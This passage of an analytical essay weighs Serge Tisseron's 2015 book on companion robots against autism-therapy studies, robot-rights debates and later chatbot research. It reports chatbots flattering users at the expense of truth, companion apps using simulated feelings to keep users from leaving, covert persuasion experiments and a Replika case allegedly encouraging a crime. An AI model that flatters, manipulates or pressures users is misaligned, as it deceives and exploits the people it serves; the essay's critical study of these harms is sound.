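The ban on human appearance is also hard to reconcile with his approval of humanoid robots in hospital corridors. He may intend the ban only for robots at home, where attachment has years to grow, but he doesn't say so in the interview.

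### Does human appearance matter?

Duris and Labossière, two psychologists from Tisseron's institute, compared a humanoid robot with a non-humanoid one in *Penser ensemble la conception d’un robot pour une meilleure prise en charge*. They worked with three groups of autistic children at a Paris day hospital between October 2018 and May 2019. One group used Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. Another used Cozmo, a palm-sized robot shaped like a construction vehicle, with two expressive blue eyes on a screen. In the third group, a human educator acted out the emotions instead of a robot. Each group had two children and two psychologists, and met for half an hour a week over 15 weeks.

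In each session, a psychologist read a story while the robot or the educator mimed the characters' emotions at the right moments. The children then retold the story, mimed emotions they chose themselves and drew a picture. A second psychologist controlled the robot from a computer or phone in plain view.

The children who worked with Nao improved more at recognising emotions in photographs of adult faces, while those who worked with Cozmo improved more at comparing expressions on children's faces. Both robot groups came to their sessions eagerly, but the two children without a robot were often agitated and rarely listened to a story to the end.

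Duris and Labossière acknowledge that two children per group are far too few for firm conclusions. The third group's sessions may have gone poorly more because of the two children in it than because it had no robot. Cozmo's cartoon eyes also make it a poor stand-in for a plain tool, so the experiment compared two expressive robots, one with a humanlike body.

The four children with robots seemed to understand that the machine had no life of its own and that the therapist was triggering its emotions, and they stayed interested anyway. This bears on Tisseron's fears because it suggests that a human shape and an expressive face don't necessarily produce a false belief, at least when the person controlling the robot is in the room.

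The review article *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot* lists a larger comparison, by Ghiglino and colleagues, of 43 children with an average age of nearly six. Training with the humanoid robot iCub improved the children's understanding of other people's thoughts and feelings more than training with Cozmo or traditional therapy did. This counts against a general ban on human-looking robots, since the human form seems to help in some therapies. The result doesn't answer Tisseron's main question, because neither study measured attachment or manipulation, and a form that helps a robot teach might also help it sell things.

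Duris and Labossière recommend choosing the robot's form to suit the therapy and avoiding a very realistic face or voice. They end by asking engineers to make robots that are "humanising" in Tisseron's sense.

### Should robots have rights?

On 18 December 2015 Tisseron debated robot rights on France Culture radio, in *Faut-il écrire la déclaration des droits (et des devoirs) des robots ?* (Gardette, 2015), with Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute in Paris, and Alain Bensoussan, the lawyer who had founded an association for robot law. Gardette, the presenter, asked whether people may torture a robot and boast about it online, given that it feels nothing.

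According to Corval's *Les revendications de droits pour les robots* (2023), Bensoussan reasons that because robots learn, their makers, operators and owners can't fully predict what they will do. He concludes that such robots have a margin of freedom, and that the law should treat them as persons of a special kind. He models this status on the company. In *Il est temps de doter les robots d'une raison d'être* (2020), an interview in Planète Robots, a magazine he directs, he points out that nineteenth-century lawmakers gave companies a legal personality separate from that of their shareholders. A robot could likewise have its own identity and capital, from which its victims could claim compensation.

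Bensoussan's *Charte des droits des robots* (2015) turned this into ten articles. A robot would have a name, an identification number, capital and a legal representative. It would also have a right to dignity, but only for the personal data it stores, so in practice this right protects the people the data describe. Most of the other articles impose duties on humans, such as insuring the robot, keeping a month's record of its operations and fitting an emergency stop.

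The article on liability conflicts most directly with Tisseron's book. It presumes that the user is responsible for what the robot does, with the makers of its software and parts next in line. If the widower's robot injured a visitor, he would have to clear himself before anyone turned to the company that designed it. Corval quotes Bruno Maisonnier, the founder of Aldebaran, on who would be morally responsible for a learning robot's behaviour: "Probably no one." Tisseron would answer that there is a programmer behind every robot. The roboticists and other experts whom Corval interviewed in 2019 also feared that robot rights would let manufacturers escape responsibility, though Corval found it hard to prove that the industry was promoting the idea for that reason.

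Bensoussan and Tisseron also draw opposite conclusions from people's attachment to robots. In *L'empathie artificielle de la personne robot*, the Planète Robots article that cites Tisseron's book, Bensoussan argues that because companion robots arouse strong feelings, the law shouldn't protect them merely as property, like "vulgar toasters". Tisseron thinks the same feelings are a reason to make robots seem more like tools.

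Tisseron's own proposal builds on an amendment to the French civil code, which on 16 February 2015 recognised animals as "living beings endowed with sensitivity". He saw an opening for "a new division of the animate world" (p. 176), with humans and animals on one side as sentient beings and robots on the other, however closely they resembled humans or animals. He adds that the better machines simulate human abilities, the more their designers must ensure that no human can ever forget the difference (p. 177).

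This is a sensible moral line, because a dog feels a kick and Pepper doesn't. The law gives it less support than Tisseron suggests. An official reply published by the Assemblée nationale shows that the same article keeps animals under the rules of property, subject to the laws that protect them. A company is a legal person even though it feels nothing. Legal personality therefore doesn't depend on sentience, so Bensoussan could accept Tisseron's line and still want robots to have capital and a representative. The better objection to his plan is that compulsory insurance, which his charter already requires, would compensate victims without creating a new kind of legal person.

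In February 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts, including Chatila, opposed the idea in an open letter that called it "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", as Euronews (2018) reported. The proposal never became law.

Kate Darling, a researcher in robot ethics at MIT, defends a more modest protection that doesn't require robots to be persons. According to Corval, she argues that people who abuse lifelike machines may get used to cruelty, so the law could restrict such abuse for the sake of humans. Corval asks why the same reasoning wouldn't protect characters in video games. Darling's concern still poses a problem for Tisseron, who fears that people will treat humans like robots but wants them to treat robots as tools. If a robot looks and talks like a person, ordering it about all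 day could get people used to ordering humans about. His ban on human appearance would reduce that risk, which is a better argument for the ban than any the autism studies provide.

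## How well do its predictions fit the chatbots that came later?

Tisseron wrote about robots such as Pepper, while the machines people now confide in are mostly programs on their phones. But he was predicting what happens when a machine responds to feelings with simulated feelings, so the chatbots that spread after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 are a fair test of his predictions.

| Prediction | Situation in late 2026 | Fit |
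|---|---|---|
| People will grow attached to machines | Nearly a quarter of French people under 40 use an AI for emotional support, friendship or love | Good |
| Machines will agree with us and flatter us | Chatbots often do, partly because of how companies train them | Good |
| Makers will hold intimate records of their users | A bankrupt company's user data is passing to a buyer | Good |
| Machines will manipulate us | Open persuasion works well, but hidden persuasion over eight weeks barely did | Partial |
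| We will prefer machines to people | Users are lonelier than others, but still see friends and family | Unproved |
| We will expect people to behave like machines | Flattery makes people less willing to make up after a quarrel, which is only part of the prediction | Unproved |

### Attachment

In January 2026, CRÉDOC, a French research centre that studies living conditions, surveyed 3,000 people aged 15 and over, using quotas to match the French population. *L'IA émotionnelle, un ami qui vous veut du bien ?* (Hoibian, 2026) reports that 23 per cent of people under 40 used an AI as psychological support, a friend or a lover. These people had a companion chatbot, meaning a conversational program used as a friend, confidant or partner, whether or not its makers designed it for that.

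"Psychological support" is a broad category that might include someone who occasionally asks ChatGPT how to sleep better before an exam. Answers about how much people's relationships with AI matter to them are better evidence of attachment. Thirty-nine per cent of people with an AI friend said the relationship mattered a great deal, as did 54 per cent of those with an AI lover. Both groups are much smaller than the full sample, so the percentages are rough, but they are hard to explain as curiosity about a new gadget.

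Use was highest among people aged 25 to 39 (25 per cent), and above average in greater Paris and among managers and professionals. Discussions of companion robots usually had other users in mind, such as elderly widowers. People with an AI lover were no more likely than average to be single or to live alone. Hoibian suggests that they may be trying out another kind of relationship, or another version of themselves, without quite betraying their partner.

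Young people elsewhere do much the same. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice.

### Do users prefer machines to people?

Two surveys suggest that people with emotional ties to AI are lonelier than others but have generally not given up on human company. In the CRÉDOC survey, 40 per cent of those with an emotional relationship with an AI said they always or often felt lonely, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else. Yet they met friends and relatives more often than average, and more of them felt they belonged to several communities. In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but about 93 per cent of them had at least one strong friendship in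 person.

The surveys can't show what causes the loneliness. Chatbots might make people lonely, lonely people might turn to chatbots, or something else might lead to both. Hoibian found that 17 per cent of people with four or five complaints such as insomnia, back pain or depression used AI for emotional support, against 6 per cent of those with none. Age also makes the reassuring result harder to interpret, because users are younger than average and young people tend to see their friends more. Hoibian concludes that AI doesn't relieve loneliness, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish that either, since the same users might have been lonelier without it.

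Randomised trials can separate these explanations, because chance decides who uses what. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject.

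People who used the chatbot most ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how much to use it, so this result, like a survey's, can't show that heavy use was the cause. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare one kind of chatbot with another but can't show whether having one makes people withdraw from other people.

The trial's comparison of voice and text bears on Tisseron's later work, which treats the voice as especially seductive. At first, people who spoke to the chatbot seemed less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but heavy users lost this advantage. Voice did not make ordinary users more dependent in this trial, though it may still deepen attachment over the years.

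### Flattery and patience

Tisseron's warning about flattering robots was perhaps his most accurate prediction. Researchers now use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of truth.

Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, trace chatbots' warm and approving manner partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a chatbot's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people preferred. If people prefer warm and approving answers, the model becomes warmer and more approving. Maurich Novelli and colleagues describe two loops that feed each other, in which the model adapts to the user's preferences and the user is drawn towards whatever the model reinforces.

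In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it made the chatbot excessively flattering. The company later said one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Flattery also affects how people treat each other. Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

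This experiment is the best evidence so far for Tisseron's fear that machines will make us worse company. It supports his remark that a robot would keep its owner from feeling ashamed more than his theory about predictability. Chatbots are agreeable but not predictable, since the same question can get a good answer one day and an invented one the next. Their users may get used to seldom being contradicted. But the experiment measured intentions just after a conversation, so it doesn't show that anyone became a worse friend or spouse.

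Hoibian found that people with an emotional tie to an AI were more likely than others to report many tensions with those close to them. Tisseron could cite this as support, but it is just as likely that people who quarrel at home want to talk to something that won't argue with them. Hoibian also asks how users will come to see a real friend who is slow to call back. Tisseron asked a very similar question in 2015, and the survey data are not enough to answer it.

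In the worst cases, a chatbot's agreement with its user can encourage a crime. COMETS, the CNRS ethics committee, cites Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II in December 2021, allegedly with encouragement from his virtual girlfriend on the companion app Replika. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a chatbot can support a user's plan without having a plan of its own.

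### Manipulation

Tisseron feared an influence that was slow, intimate and hard to notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something like it in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up over eight weeks. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

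The chatbot could change minds, but it did so far better when it tried openly. Tisseron worried more about hidden persuasion, so this result reverses his order of concern. It also weakens his hope that reminding people they are dealing with a machine will protect them. However, the experiment doesn't cover his main case, because the participants hadn't spent years with a companion they loved. Changing someone's view of economic policy is also different from selling a lonely man a better mattress on the evening he feels worst.

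Some companion apps use emotional pressure to keep users talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In roughly two cases in five, the app tried to hold the user back, for example by suggesting that they were leaving too soon or that it would feel neglected. In experiments, such replies prolonged the conversation. This is close to what Tisseron described, because the app uses simulated emotion to exploit the user's politeness and affection. Little is at stake each time, but the practice serves the company rather than the user.

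### Surveillance

Tisseron's book raises concerns about surveillance, and a bankruptcy in 2026 added the question of what happens to the records when the company fails. Character.AI let people talk with invented characters and had more than 50 million downloads, by Hoibian's count. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

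Users' conversations were among Character.AI's remaining valuable assets. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to their sale, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, which a court still has to approve. Character.AI said in its notice of the auction that the service would continue and that user data would be transferred with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

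Attachment makes it hard for users to refuse the transfer of their conversations to a chatbot's new owner. If they want to keep talking to the same character, the new owner needs those conversations because they contain the shared history. Tisseron's "right to the silence of chips" would do little about a confession already stored on a server.

Character.AI's bankruptcy also complicates Tisseron's view that favourite companions sell better than sociable machines. The company attracted a huge audience with such companions and still failed, though the lawsuits make its failure a poor test of the business alone.

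### Attachment without a body

The book is most visibly wrong about bodies. ChatGPT has no face or body, so Tisseron's ban on human appearance would not affect its voice, its compliments or its use of "I". Hoibian asks whether the state should regulate these features, including phrases such as "you're perfectly right" and announcements that the chatbot is about to speak frankly.

A body may even make intimacy harder. COMETS points out that physical robots move about in shared spaces, so they are less suited to private, intimate exchange than virtual ones. People can take their phones to bed, however, and some participants in Hoibian's study valued being able to unburden themselves in the middle of the night without bothering their real friends.

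The same thing happened to Tisseron's idea that an owner might make a robot resemble a dead relative. COMETS describes "deadbots", programs that imitate the words, voice or manner of someone who has died. The widower would need only recordings and an app, not a robot, to hear an imitation of his wife's voice.

Several of Tisseron's other rules still apply to chatbots. A company can give its chatbot less personality and limit how far it pretends to return affection. His permanently connected "robject" is a fair description of a phone with a chatbot on it. Most of his examples had arms and eyes, but he understood the machines' connectivity better than their physical form. If humanoid robots become common in homes, his ban on human appearance will matter again, but by then many buyers will already be attached to the chatbots that run in these robots.

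### From tool to colleague

Tisseron moved towards talking machines, but in his 2018 newspaper column he still had robots with faces in mind. He warned that their simplified expressions would lead us to simplify our own, a concern that hardly applies to text chatbots. But he also feared that machines which respond according to our past choices would shut us in "bubbles", which anticipates chatbots that tell users what they already think.

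Two years before ChatGPT came out, Tisseron published *L'Emprise insidieuse des machines parlantes* ("The insidious hold of talking machines"). In an Élucid interview, *Les IA sont plus dangereuses que les écrans et les réseaux sociaux* (2026), he explained that he wrote it because a voice creates the illusion of a human presence, so people risk becoming as attached to talking machines as to humans, or more so. The book deserves more credit for foresight than the one about robots, but its emphasis on the voice was too narrow, since people also become attached to chatbots that communicate by text.

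Tisseron's biggest change concerns the word "tool". In 2018 he insisted that a robot must remain a tool. *At Ludoviales, Serge Tisseron warns* (Fourcaud, 2026) summarises a talk on 18 March 2026 in which he advised people to treat AI "as colleagues rather than tools". He reasoned that we trust a tool to work, whereas AI is full of errors and is neither fully reliable nor predictable, so we should check what it tells us as we would check a colleague's work.

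The two statements are partly about different questions. The earlier one was about the place of robots in care, and the later one was about how far to trust what a chatbot says. But "colleague" is a risky word for someone who has spent a decade warning against confusing machines with people, because colleagues have duties and can be embarrassed by their mistakes. People also already know how to distrust a tool without thinking of it as a person, as when a cook checks a cake because the oven is unreliable.

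Maurich Novelli and colleagues have much the same worries as Tisseron but recommend the opposite of his new advice. They want people to treat conversational AI mainly as a tool that supports human relationships, because the user confides in a machine that offers no reciprocity, vulnerability or accountability. Tisseron held this position in 2018, and it suits emotional use better than his new one. His new advice makes more sense in a classroom, where the danger is that a pupil will mistake a fluent answer for a correct one.

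In the same talk he warned that many people look to AI for a kind of maternal substitute, and that designers create a "deceptive anthropomorphism" to keep users hooked. PUF published his next book, *Machines maternelles*, in 2026 with the subtitle "When AI takes care of us". The comparison with mothers makes sense in light of Winnicott's work, from which Tisseron had taken the account of the infant's comforter. Winnicott's "good enough" mother adapts almost completely to her newborn and then less and less, so that the child learns to bear frustration. Training a chatbot to please does nothing to make it adapt less over time.

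By September 2026 Tisseron was also criticising the business model. According to the introduction to the Élucid interview, he thinks AI is opening an "economy of attachment", in which companies earn money from users' emotional bond with a product, not just their attention. Hoibian had used the same phrase in June to forecast that digital companies might try to become people's main companion and then steer them towards products and services. Élucid reports that Tisseron now wants society to treat AI as a common good. This goes much further than his earlier hope that buyers would refuse companion robots, and is more consistent if attachment weakens buyers' judgement.

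### What French experts ask for

Two French expert bodies have since taken up the problem. One of them, COMETS, issued an opinion in 2024 that used "social robots" to cover chatbots as well as machines with bodies. COMETS mainly addressed public researchers, because their work on smoother conversation and more expressive faces helps companies build products that people become attached to. It asked them to consider whether a robot needs a human form or simulated emotions, and to set up an observatory to follow users over the long term.

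The committee that issued this opinion consulted Tisseron, listed his 2015 book in its bibliography and cited a 2018 interview in which he described how people may slide from conscious projection into animism. This shows that its members knew his work, but not that the book shaped their recommendations. They also consulted Paul Dumouchel, who rejects the view of emotion on which much of Tisseron's argument rests.

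The second body was a government commission of nine experts, including psychiatrists, lawyers and computer scientists. It held 55 hearings and delivered its report to President Macron on 10 November 2026. The commission warns in the official summary, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protéger sans empêcher*, that excessive anthropomorphism and flattery, especially in AI companions, can make users emotionally dependent. It also expects an "economy of cognition", in which companies make money from human thought. Raphaël Gaillard, a psychiatrist and one of the commission's three chairs, told the news agency AFP that generative AI is always available and has no intention "other than to keep you online" (published by Blick as *L'IA vous flatte pour monétiser votre cerveau, selon un psychiatre*, 2026).

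The commission made 18 recommendations, none of which has legal force yet. According to Xinhua's *French experts recommend tighter regulation of generative AI* (2026), it wants strict rules on flattery and anthropomorphism from the design stage, and a risk assessment before a consumer system goes on sale. It also wants approved researchers to have access to data on how companies train their models and make money from them, which would help with the studies that COMETS requested. According to Lui's *Édito IA : la flatterie des chatbots, un modèle d'affaires* (2026), a magazine editorial that relies on another site's account, the commission wants companies to switch off overly human features by default and let people see what a system has inferred about them.

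These proposals deal with the features that a ban on human appearance misses. Tisseron's early remedies relied a good deal on educated buyers. The commission also wants more education, but it holds that protection shouldn't depend on users or the people around them. The commission has the better case, since people in Cheng's experiments trusted the flattering chatbot more.

It is less clear how much emotional bias should be removed from these systems. CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*, which introduces an interview with the computer scientist Serena Villata, another of the chairs, summarises the report as a plea to remove all of it. Some users would then lose something they value. Hoibian notes that nearly a quarter of psychiatric posts in French public hospitals are vacant, and that Paris has almost 60 times as many psychiatrists per head as the Haute-Marne, a rural department in the east.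 For a distressed person there at night, a kind reply may be better than a cold one, provided that it is honest and tells them where to find human help.
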